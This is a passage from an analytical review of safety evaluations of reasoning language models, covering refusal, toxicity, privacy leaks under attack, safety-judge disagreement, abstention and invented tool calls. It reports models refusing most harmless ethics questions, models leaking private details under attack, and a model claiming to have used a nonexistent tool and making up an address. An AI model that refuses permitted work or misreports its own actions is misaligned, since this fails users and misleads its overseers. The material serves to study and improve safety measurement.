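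They tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six dimensions: refusal of harmful requests, toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgment, privacy, and questions about news from before and after the models' training data ends. They grouped the reasoning models by training method. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) group contains the s1.1 models, the distilled group contains four R1-distilled models, and the GRPO group contains models they describe as trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled models also had supervised fine-tuning, but on many more examples than the SFT group.

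| Average | Instruct | SFT | GRPO | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Agreement with stereotypes, neutral prompt | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Private details leaked under attack | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,200 offensive openings, and an automated service scored the text from 0 to 100. In the stereotyping test, the models agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Rich people are smelly". In the privacy test, the prompt contained personal details of five people and three examples of someone asking for such details and getting them, followed by one more request.

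Kini and colleagues report that the safety score on harmful requests was 80% for instruct models and 20% for distilled ones. All four distilled models were trained from base models, so distillation could not have removed an instruct model's refusals. The paper gives no scores for individual models on this test.

### Averages over different models

The toxicity score of 17.7 is an average over all five instruct models, whose scores range from 8.1 to 32.6. Each training route covers only some of the model sizes, so its average should be compared with the scores of instruct models of the same size and family.

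| Route | Change from the average of all five | Change from the instruct models paired with that route |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +24.2 | +18.0 |
| GRPO | +13.7 | +21.7 |
| Distilled | +2.6 | +0.3 |

Kini and colleagues report that SFT raised toxicity most. But in their own model pairings, GRPO raised it more, and the distilled models were about as toxic as the models they were paired with.

The stereotyping result for GRPO comes almost entirely from one model. The 14.4% average is the mean of 43.0% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, 0.0% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.2% for DeepCoder-14B. The last two rates are within a percentage point of those for the paired instruct models.

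### What DeepScaleR started from

Kini and colleagues compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is not one of the models it was trained from. According to the model card reposted by seokhyun in *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, DeepScaleR's developers applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Alibaba's Qwen team recommends its Qwen2.5-Math models only for mathematics.

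Since Kini and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the effect of reinforcement learning alone is DeepScaleR's score minus the distilled model's.

| Measure | Instruct | R1-Distill | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR minus instruct | DeepScaleR minus parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 | +11.7 | +0.3 |
| Stereotyping, neutral prompt | 16.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% | +27.0 | +4.0 |
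| Stereotyping, prompt hostile to a named group | 5.0% | 23.0% | 19.7% | +14.7 | −3.3 |
| Leaks under attack | 96.3% | 40.0% | 50.5% | −45.8 | +10.5 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.0% | 49.8% | 46.4% | +46.4 | −3.4 |
| Refusals of questions about later events | 29.1% | 13.5% | 13.9% | −15.2 | +0.4 |

Nearly all of the difference in toxicity and most of the difference in stereotyping existed before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then increased stereotyping with one prompt and reduced it with another. DeepScaleR leaks far less private information than the instruct model, but 10.5 points more than its parent. The percentages are consistent with 1,800 requests per condition, so that increase is well beyond sampling error if the requests are independent.

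Kini and colleagues added a programming model, DeepCoder-1.5B, to check whether the rise in toxicity was specific to mathematical training. It scored 23.9, close to DeepScaleR, and they took this as a sign that GRPO itself was responsible. But according to Agentica's model card for *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*, this model also started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already scored 23.3. The shared parent explains the similar scores better than GRPO does. Agentica had removed the KL penalty from its version of GRPO, so training did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, yet its toxicity barely changed.

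Results were similar for a second pair, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, which was trained from it. Agreement with stereotypes rose from 0.0% in the parent to 0.2% in DeepCoder with the neutral prompt, from 54.0% to 57.0% with the prompt hostile to a named group, and from 4.0% to 5.6% with a general jailbreak prompt.

These runs show little sign that the reward selected for toxic or prejudiced answers. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had little safety training and a reward that weakens refusals would have had few to weaken. The rest of the gap, between the distilled model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, from the mathematics model that DeepSeek fine-tuned (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), or from the safety training that only the instruct model received. Separating these would require scores for the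 mathematics model, which Kini and colleagues didn't test.

The same pairing affects their explanation. They propose that behavior gets worse as a model drifts from its instruct version, and they measure the drift by KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{Q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the reasoning model, $Q$ is the instruct model and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response $y$ to prompt $x$. For DeepScaleR and the distilled model, $Q$ is a sibling, so the sum measures the distance between two separately trained models, not how far training moved either one. With the neutral toxicity prompts, the distance is 357 for the distilled model and 346 for DeepScaleR, which again suggests that reinforcement learning changed little. The sum also grows with response length. At an average of 0.5 per token, a 100-token response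 gives 50 and an 800-token response gives 400, even though their tokens are equally unusual on average.

### When lost ability looks like lost ethics

The SFT group had the worst scores on ethics. Its accuracy was 25.7% on short moral questions that only required answering "wrong" or "not wrong", compared with 59.1% for instruct models. The questions were all harmless, but the SFT group refused to answer 82.7% of them.

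These scores don't show that the s1.1 models have worse moral judgment. The accuracy figure excludes refusals, and s1.1-1.5B refused every question, so the 25.7% is an average for the other two models on the roughly one question in four that they answered. When Kini and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, s1.1-1.5B stopped refusing entirely. Examples would fix a failure to give the verdict in the expected form, but they wouldn't remove a moral objection. The 7B and 14B models refused even more often with the examples.

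Instruct models also produced some strange scores. On longer moral questions with five examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 2.3% right while refusing almost none. The questions had two possible answers, so the model must have either distinguished right answers from wrong ones and given the wrong ones, or kept giving one answer when the other was correct for most scenarios, and in both cases the score is a poor measure of moral judgment.

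The factual questions show how much depends on format. None of the three s1.1 models gave a single answer that exactly matched the answer key for 2023 news questions, while their instruct counterparts matched 2.7% to 11.0%. Kini and colleagues also counted responses that contained the correct answer among other words. Adding the two kinds together gives a different picture:

| Size | Instruct, exact match | s1.1, exact match | Instruct, correct answer anywhere | s1.1, correct answer anywhere |
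|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| 7B | 9.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 6.2% |
| 14B | 11.0% | 0.0% | 19.6% | 9.9% |

By this count, the smallest model lost nothing and the other two lost about half. Some of that loss is a real decline. But s1.1-1.5B also did worse than its instruct counterpart on all three mathematics tests, so it is more accurate to say that fine-tuning damaged the model than that it made the model better at reasoning but less ethical.

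A model can also appear to behave better because it has lost ability. Under attack, the distilled models leaked 46.8 points less than the instruct models, but they refused only 14.6% of the requests. About 36% of their responses neither leaked the requested detail nor refused to give it. About two thirds of the apparent gain in privacy therefore came from something other than refusal, perhaps wrong details or reasoning that never reached an answer. Similarly, the rise in leaks from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to DeepScaleR probably came mostly from the model becoming better at completing the task, since refusals fell by only 2.5 points while responses that neither leaked nor refused fell by 8.0.

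In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruct models on ordinary tasks using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After each pass through the data, they gave the models 1,840 unsafe questions and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to measure the share of harmful responses. They compared each fine-tuned model with the model it was trained from.

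| Model | Before fine-tuning | After GSM8K | After ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 35.8% |

GSM8K consists of arithmetic problems with written solutions, and ARC consists of science questions that the model answers with one letter. After training on ARC, the Qwen models replied with a single letter to almost anything, including requests for harmful instructions. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, which made the models seem much more dangerous than before, even though a single letter contains no harmful instructions.

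A model can become less harmful while complying with more requests. As fine-tuning on general instructions continued, Llama-1B's harmfulness score fell while its compliance rate, as scored by SORRY-Bench's judge, mostly rose. A model can comply without doing harm by answering a dangerous question safely or by trying to help and producing something useless. The result also depended on the choice of questions. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was less harmful than its parent on SORRY-Bench's prompts but more harmful on a set drawn from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

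Measures of abstention have the same weakness. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted a factual question as "not attempted" when no answer could be extracted from the response. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unattempted and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B left 102, but these counts include badly formatted answers as well as honest admissions of ignorance.

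### Disagreement between judges

Even when every answer is coherent, judges often disagree about which ones are harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an automated attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 4.6% based on human labels. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, but nearly all of those were clearly failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that people had labeled as successful attacks.

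A judge can get the overall success rate about right and still be mostly wrong about which responses succeeded. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes and flagged 45 responses that people considered harmless. It flagged 58 responses in total, a rate of 5.6%, which is only a percentage point above the human figure. The rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% if a 3 counted as success but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

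A judge's instructions can matter more than the model it runs on. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.23 across a panel of seven judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two judges that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of them built on the StrongReject scoring rubric, had a kappa of only 0.03, while the SORRY-Bench and AILuminate judges, which ran on models from different companies, had a kappa of 0.67.

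Changing only the judge model also changes the result. *MUSE* (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 identical instructions for judging 190 conversation turns. GPT-4o marked the tested models as complying in 12.1% of the turns, while GPT-5.2 did so in 4.7%. Both DeepSeek and Zhou et al. used GPT-4o as the judge when comparing R1 with V3, so the unsafe rates they reported may be too high for both models.

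A strict or lenient judge doesn't necessarily make a comparison unfair. Suppose a judge flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless ones. A model whose true unsafe rate is $r$ then gets a measured rate of $sr+f(1-r)$. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is

$$(s-f)(r_1-r_2)$$

As long as $s$ is larger than $f$, the judge can shrink the gap but can't reverse it. The counts from *What Counts as Attack Success?* give $s=0.94$ and $f=0.02$ for Llama Guard 3, and $s=0.56$ and $f=0.006$ for HarmBench's classifier. At these rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9.2 points with Llama Guard and 5.6 with the classifier. Latif and colleagues measured two gaps between OLMo 3's Think and Instruct models, 3.7 and 10.5 points, which could differ for this reason.

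A judge that makes different errors on the two models can seriously distort the comparison. If neither model gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of the parent's answers and 8% of the reasoning model's, it will report a gap of 6 points. This could easily happen because reasoning models tend to write longer and more detailed answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) similarly argues that a jailbreak may seem to work better only because it produces text that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. On 6,442 responses with human labels, the judges it examines did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that how much judges disagree varies across safety criteria, so a judge's error rate may also differ between two models that fail on different topics.

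### System prompts, templates, length limits and filters

A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's message. Kini and colleagues repeated the toxicity test with three kinds of system prompt, and the gap between the same two models' scores varied greatly. Each cell gives the reasoning model's score minus the instruct model's.

| Reasoning model and instruct model | Neutral | Told to be toxic | Told not to be toxic |
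|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +8.6 | −10.2 | +13.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −16.9 | −11.1 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +11.5 | +42.0 | +6.6 |

When told to be toxic, the Qwen instruct model complies and scores 57.4, so s1.1-7B looks safer in comparison. The Llama instruct model scores only 8.1 with the same prompts, so its distilled counterpart looks far worse.

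DeepSeek advises against using any system prompt with its R1 models, including in benchmarks, in the model card for *DeepSeek-R1*. Kini and colleagues used one in every test, even if it was only "You are a helpful assistant", so they ran the distilled models outside the recommended settings. DeepSeek also warns that these models sometimes skip their reasoning by opening the trace and closing it at once, so it recommends making every response begin with the marker that opens a trace. If testers omit that step, many of the answers they collect from a reasoning model may have been given without reasoning.

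That marker usually belongs to the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around each message. A model's name doesn't identify which template a study used. For example, the copy of DeepScaleR that seokhyun posted has the original weights but a chat template taken from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Tu and colleagues found that changes in templates and dataset versions shifted mathematics scores by several points. The effect on refusal is less well established.

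Length limits can reverse a result. Agentica compared DeepCoder-14B with its true parent on programming problems at three limits.

| Maximum length in tokens | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50.2% | 45.6% |
| 32,000 | 53.0% | 57.9% |
| 64,000 | 53.0% | 60.6% |

DeepCoder writes longer responses, and the lowest length limit cuts many of them off before the answer. If this happened in a safety test, a judge that reads only final answers would probably call the response safe, because it would have no answer to read. R1's much lower HarmBench score with its trace included suggests that a judge that also reads traces might call the same response unsafe.

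Filters around a hosted model can hide large differences between the models themselves. DeepSeek's own filter reduced the jailbreak gap between R1 and V3 from 49.5 points to 2.0. In Arrieta and colleagues' test, o3-mini's unsafe rate was 1.2% with OpenAI's filter but could have been as high as 46.0% without it, depending on how the model would have answered the blocked prompts. The distilled R1 model's unsafe rate of 12.0% falls inside that range, so we can't tell from this test which model was safer.

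### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for studies of RLVR. It includes equal sampling budgets, repeated runs, a count of abstentions and a check that the results survive changes to the judge. For comparisons of safety or honesty, the minimum would be:

1. Use the exact parent. If training had several stages, test the checkpoint before each one. An instruct sibling is still a useful comparison for someone choosing between two products.
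2. Give both models the same questions and the same system prompt, or none. Use each model's own chat template and publish it.
3. Allow enough length for nearly all responses to finish, use the same number of samples for each model, and count unfinished responses separately.
4. Judge the same part of the response with the same instructions and cutoff. Have people label a sample from each model, so that any difference in the judge's errors becomes visible, and repeat the scoring with a second judge that has different instructions.
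5. Run both models without outside filters. Where that's impossible, report blocked prompts as a separate category.
6. Test both models on harmless questions in the same format, and separate refusals from answers that are safe, harmful or unusable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring perplexity, which is how improbable another language model finds the text, to catch incoherent responses before a judge scores them.

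## Training runs measured before and after

When researchers train a model themselves and test it before and after the run, they know exactly which model it came from. Both versions share the same pretraining and earlier safety tuning, so any difference beyond sampling error comes from that run. Comparing siblings such as R1 and V3 can't isolate a single run in this way. One run is enough to measure the size of a change, but to find its cause, researchers need a second run from the same checkpoint with one thing changed, such as which answers earn a reward.

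### Refusal after RLVR and after fine-tuning on traces

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. Six were trained with RLVR, three of them by the team itself, and two with SFT on reasoning traces. The team gave each model 1,418 harmful prompts, including 1,000 from BeaverTails, and used HarmBench's classifier to judge which answers were harmful. On average, the share of answers judged harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining safety.

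The RLVR average covers six runs with very different starting points. The last two columns below follow from the published rates.

| RLVR run | Parent | BeaverTails unsafe rate, before and after | Change in standard errors | Change on all prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, maths | 7B base | 26.1%, 28.2% | +1.1 | +2.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, maths | 7B maths base | 62.6%, 52.6% | −4.5 | −8.8 |
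| Team's own, maths | 7B maths base | 62.6%, 38.0% | −11.4 | −20.4 |
| CodeR1, code | 7B instruct | 14.3%, 14.9% | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Team's own, maths | 7B instruct | 14.3%, 17.1% | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| Team's own, maths | 32B instruct | 9.9%, 15.7% | +3.9 | +4.0 |

Both falls come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the BeaverTails prompts before training and so had little safety to lose. The unsafe rate rose in the other four runs. Giving each run equal weight,

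$$\frac{2.6-8.8-20.4+0.6+2.3+4.0}{6}\approx-3.3$$

which matches the published average apart from rounding. Without the two runs from the mathematics model, the average is +2.4 points. The significance test has the same problem. It asks whether the average change is above zero, and it returns a p-value of 1.000 because the average is below zero. That result can't rule out harm in any single run.

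To see which rises are larger than chance would produce, we can compare each one with its standard error. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ prompts, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The 32B instruct model's rise of 5.8 points on BeaverTails (standard error 1.5) is too large to attribute to chance, even allowing for six comparisons. The 7B instruct model's rise of 2.8 points (standard error 1.6) could be due to chance. The rises for the base model and CodeR1 are even smaller relative to their standard errors.

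The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same 1,000 prompts. If the answers were unrelated, the verdict would change between models on about 265 prompts. If it changed on fewer than about 200, the 7B model's rise would also be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The published rates don't show how many verdicts changed, so the 7B result remains borderline.

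Cho and colleagues also used a second judge, which scored each answer from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful). On BeaverTails, the 32B model's average score rose from 1.09 to 1.35, so it became less safe by both measures. The two measures gave different results for other runs. CodeR1's score fell from 1.45 to 1.20 while its unsafe rate barely changed. The mathematics model from SimpleRL-Zoo scored 2.90 before training and 2.86 after, even though its unsafe rate fell by 10 points. The fall in its unsafe rate may reflect a change in how the model wrote its answers, since HarmBench's classifier doesn't count harmful content that is vague or very short.

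### How much the runs taught

Three of the models share a parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the large gap between RLVR and SFT is harder to attribute to differences between parent models. Mathematics scores show how much each of the three gained from its training.

| Model | Unsafe rate, all prompts | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 9.8% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| After RLVR | 13.8% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
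| OpenThinker, after SFT | 25.0% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| s1.1, after SFT | 44.1% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The two SFT models became much less safe than the RLVR model, but they also improved far more at mathematics. The RLVR model solved three more of the 500 MATH500 problems than its parent and one more of the 30 AIME problems. The team's 7B instruct model scored a point lower on MATH500 after training. None of these runs used RLVR to turn an ordinary instruct model into a strong reasoning model, so they don't show how doing that affects refusal.

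Cho and colleagues stopped training early and don't report the number of steps. R1-Zero, which gained far more on AIME, trained for 10,400 steps. The KL penalty can't explain the difference, since its coefficient was 0.001 for both R1-Zero and Cho and colleagues' 32B model. A longer run could damage refusal more, or the damage could level off. The paper includes no experiment on longer runs, but it does include a theorem, discussed in the next section, about how far such training can change safety.

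The judging may also inflate the SFT results. The two SFT models write long traces, and Cho and colleagues don't describe removing them before the classifier read the responses. Including the trace in what was judged made R1 look much worse on HarmBench, and a similar effect could account for part of the rise here. Every prompt also ended with "Let's think step by step" and left out the chat template in which the instruct models had learned to refuse. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, but the rates may not match what users would see.

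s1.1's unsafe rate was also 19 points higher than OpenThinker's, although the two models had the same parent, the same kind of training and similar mathematics scores. The choice of traces must therefore matter a good deal. On prompts asking for hate speech, OpenThinker was no worse than its parent (5.6% against 6.7%), while s1.1 reached 20.2%.

### Scores after each stage of an open pipeline

Developers of open pipelines publish a checkpoint after every training stage, which allows another kind of before-and-after measurement. The numbers below show how OLMo 3's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench changed at each stage, calculated by subtracting neighboring rows in Latif and colleagues' results. They are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model became safer.

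| Branch and judge | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, Claude Haiku 4.5 | −36.0 | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench's judge | −41.2 | +10.7 | −0.8 |
| Think, Claude Haiku 4.5 | −30.1 | +3.3 | −4.6 |
| Think, SORRY-Bench's judge | −20.5 | +11.4 | −11.7 |

Reinforcement learning made the Think model safer according to both judges, by more than two standard errors with Claude Haiku and more than three with SORRY-Bench's judge. It had almost no effect on the Instruct model's safety. Preference tuning was the stage that made the models less safe, in both branches, though the declines were clearly beyond sampling error only with SORRY-Bench's judge.

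The Think model's disadvantage was already present after SFT. It later shrank by about a third with Claude Haiku as judge and by about half with SORRY-Bench's judge. Latif and colleagues found that the gap also narrowed on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful prompts, from 9.0 percentage points after SFT to 5.5 at the end of training. The Instruct model's unsafe rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8% over that period, while the Think model's rose from 13.8% to 15.3%.

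In both the OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5 families, learning to imitate long reasoning goes with weaker refusal, and the reinforcement learning that follows or replaces it weakens refusal much less or not at all. But SFT made OLMo 3 Think safer than its base parent, whereas it made OpenThinker and s1.1 less safe than their instruct parent. The direction of the change depends on the starting model, since only the instruct parent refused many requests to begin with.

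The effect of applying reinforcement learning directly to OLMo 3's base model depended heavily on the training prompts. After training on mathematics, the unsafe rate was 3.9 points lower than the base model's on SORRY-Bench and 3.8 points higher on AILuminate (39.2% against 35.4%), with both changes within sampling error. The Qwen2.5 base model that SimpleRL-Zoo trained on mathematics also changed little. Training OLMo 3's base model on general prompts, however, clearly raised the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers had already mixed instruction examples and reasoning traces into the last part of pretraining, so none of the OLMo 3 runs began with a pure text predictor.

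### Reinforcement learning on arithmetic in a small model

In the runs described so far, RLVR never lowered an instruct model's score by more than a few points. *Similar Models Learn Differently* reports a much larger drop. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro used a partly trained 1B model from OLMo 2, an earlier family, to study how an RLVR stage affects refusal when nothing in it concerns safety. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on OLMo 2, credits the family's own RLVR stage with improvements across their evaluations.

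The team used two versions of the model, one whose pretraining ended on ordinary web text and another whose ended on text about safety. After the same SFT, both refused nearly 90% of harmful requests. The team then trained these checkpoints with GRPO on one of two arithmetic tasks, or with DPO on general preference data. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell, averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests and three random seeds.

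| Training after SFT | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, greatest common divisor of two numbers | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO, reaching a target number by arithmetic | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO, general preference data | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Both versions were rewarded only for correct arithmetic on the same questions, and they learned equally well. On the greatest common divisor task, both went from almost zero to about 59% correct. But one version lost nearly three times as many refusals as the other. Selection by the reward can't explain that difference, which suggests that earlier training had established refusal more firmly in one version than in the other. That wouldn't explain why the version with safety text lost any refusals at all.

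The loss may well be smaller in a full-sized model. The 1B model had seen only 49 billion tokens when the experiment began. After DPO it refused about 57% of harmful requests, while a version that had seen roughly 4 trillion tokens still refused about 85% after the same training. The team also identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", and checked this method against a trained classifier for the SFT and DPO models but not for the GRPO ones. A model that has just learned to produce numbers might answer a harmful request with a calculation, which would count as a lost refusal even though it wouldn't help anyone do harm.

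Still, the arithmetic runs taught their models a new skill, which the Qwen2.5 instruct runs hardly did. If models refuse less as they learn something unrelated, the small losses in Cho and colleagues' runs may partly reflect how little those runs changed the models.

### Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data

Other kinds of training that leave out safety can also weaken refusals. Earlier work had found that instruct models can lose some of their refusals after fine-tuning on harmless instructions without reasoning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found a comparatively modest loss from ordinary harmless data in their tests. They add that some of the supposedly harmless datasets contain examples flagged by content moderation, which may explain part of the original effect.

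Wang and colleagues argue that the effect on safety depends mainly on which behavior the training changes. If an instruct model tends to refuse a harmless question because it sounds dangerous, training it on an example that answers the question teaches it to answer where it would have refused, and this can spread to harmful requests. In their experiments, harmless examples of this kind weakened refusal far more than ordinary ones, unless the model could fit them by relying on a superficial feature.

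An instruct model doesn't normally refuse mathematics problems, so training on them should require little change to its refusal behavior, and the loss of refusal should be modest. The RLVR results for Qwen2.5 fit that prediction, as do Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results for SFT on GSM8K's short arithmetic solutions, which raised the harmful response rates of two Llama models by 1.8 points each. The studies used different prompts and judges, but on this evidence RLVR on mathematics reduces an instruct model's refusal about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics does. Ordinary preference tuning can reduce it more than either, as it did in OLMo 3 and the small OLMo 2 model.

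The losses in OpenThinker and s1.1, 15 and 34 points, are too large for this account to explain. Their training data also consisted of problems that the parent would not have refused, but with long traces instead of short solutions. Latif and colleagues cite earlier research which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. This may explain the losses, because a model that has learned to begin every response by working on the problem may skip the point at which it used to refuse. The obvious test is to fine-tune two copies of the same parent on the same problems, one with short solutions and one with long traces, but neither Cho and colleagues nor Vishnubhotla and colleagues did this.

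### Admitting ignorance after reinforcement learning

The reward acts much more directly on abstention. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, to train four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to give "I don't know" as the final answer if the model didn't know, but all the problems in the standard run had solutions, and only a correct solution earned a reward.

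Shi and colleagues then tested the models on questions that have no answer, including word problems with missing information and factual questions such as where all aliens live. After training, all four models abstained less often on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the 600 unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% after it, a drop of about ten standard errors. The models' abstention rates were low even before training, averaging between zero and about 20%.

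The team also ran a version that replaced 10% of the training set with unanswerable problems, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to create these problems by altering solvable ones, for instance by deleting a necessary number. Each cell gives the abstention rate after the standard run, then after the modified run.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems | Unanswerable factual questions | Altered competition problems |
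|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 1%, 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 2%, 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 0%, 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 0%, 1% |

Three of the models abstained far more often than the models from the standard run. The small mathematics model hardly improved, perhaps because it almost never said "I don't know" during training, so the reward had little to reinforce. It did learn to abstain when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Replacing only 1% of the problems with unanswerable ones had little effect on any model.

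The results support selection, since changing which answers earned a reward reversed the trait. They don't quite rule out neglect, because the experiment changed the questions and the reward together. It had to, since in reinforcement learning an unanswerable problem can teach a model to abstain only if abstaining earns a reward. The standard run also lacked a control for forgetting, such as an equally long run that neither rewarded nor penalized "I don't know". But neglect seems less likely given that the run lasted only about 200 steps, a fiftieth as many as R1-Zero's, and two of the three larger models ended it abstaining on 1% of the questions or fewer. Refusal of harmful requests held up much better in the Qwen2.5 runs, where the training problems gave the model no reason to refuse. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that abstention fell during Tulu 3's RLVR stage also supports selection.

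The recovery is less impressive than it looks in the table. All of the answerable questions in the evaluation were about mathematics, so a model that abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions might have said "I don't know" to almost any factual question. The training slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on mathematics, from 90% to 85% on GSM8K. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged about 13% of them faulty, so some of the training may have rewarded a model for giving up on a problem it could have solved.

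The scoring was also strict, counting only the exact phrase in the required box as an abstention. A model that explained what was missing but then worked through the problem with an assumed value would have counted as failing to abstain. Under AbstentionBench's scoring, it would have received credit for pointing out the gap.

### Invented tools

A model that works as an agent can also make up a tool, meaning a function that looks something up or carries out an action. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that a model can't fulfill without a particular tool, then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. When asked to use a restaurant address tool that didn't exist, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St,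 Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues trained this model with GRPO on tasks that require tools. They ran the training twice with the same data and reward, once requiring the model to reason before each tool call and once without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses to 296 requests in each test.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucinated, no tools | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
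|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The rise in the first test is within sampling error without reasoning but very large with it. Ordinary instruction following declined only slightly (one benchmark score fell from 62.4 to 59.8), so the model had not simply become worse overall. Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step drives the increase more than reinforcement learning itself does.

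However, the reasoning run raised the reward by 0.23 and the other run by only 0.06, so the reasoning model had also learned much more from data in which a suitable tool was always available. Yin and colleagues saved checkpoints every 100 steps in their standard reasoning run. Comparing the two runs when each had reached a reward of 0.28 would show whether reasoning still made the difference. The test with an irrelevant tool is also less convincing than the test with no tool, because the model was told in its system prompt that it needed to call functions.

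Yin and colleagues partly reversed the rise in hallucination by using DPO to train the reasoning model to prefer admitting that a tool was missing. Its hallucination rate with no tools fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, still well above the original 34.8%, and its reward on the training task dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. A system prompt forbidding tools that the user had not provided made almost no difference.

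The tool training may have taught the model to call a tool whatever the circumstances, so Yin and colleagues also trained the same starting model on GSM8K, which involves no tools. Hallucination rose steadily in both tests as the model's arithmetic improved. They published this result as curves without numbers, so its size is hard to compare with that of the tool runs. They also compared released instruct and reasoning models, and the reasoning model did worse each time. For example, the hallucination rate with no tools was 10.8% for V3 and 17.6% for R1. However, most of these comparisons use siblings or models whose exact parent is uncertain.

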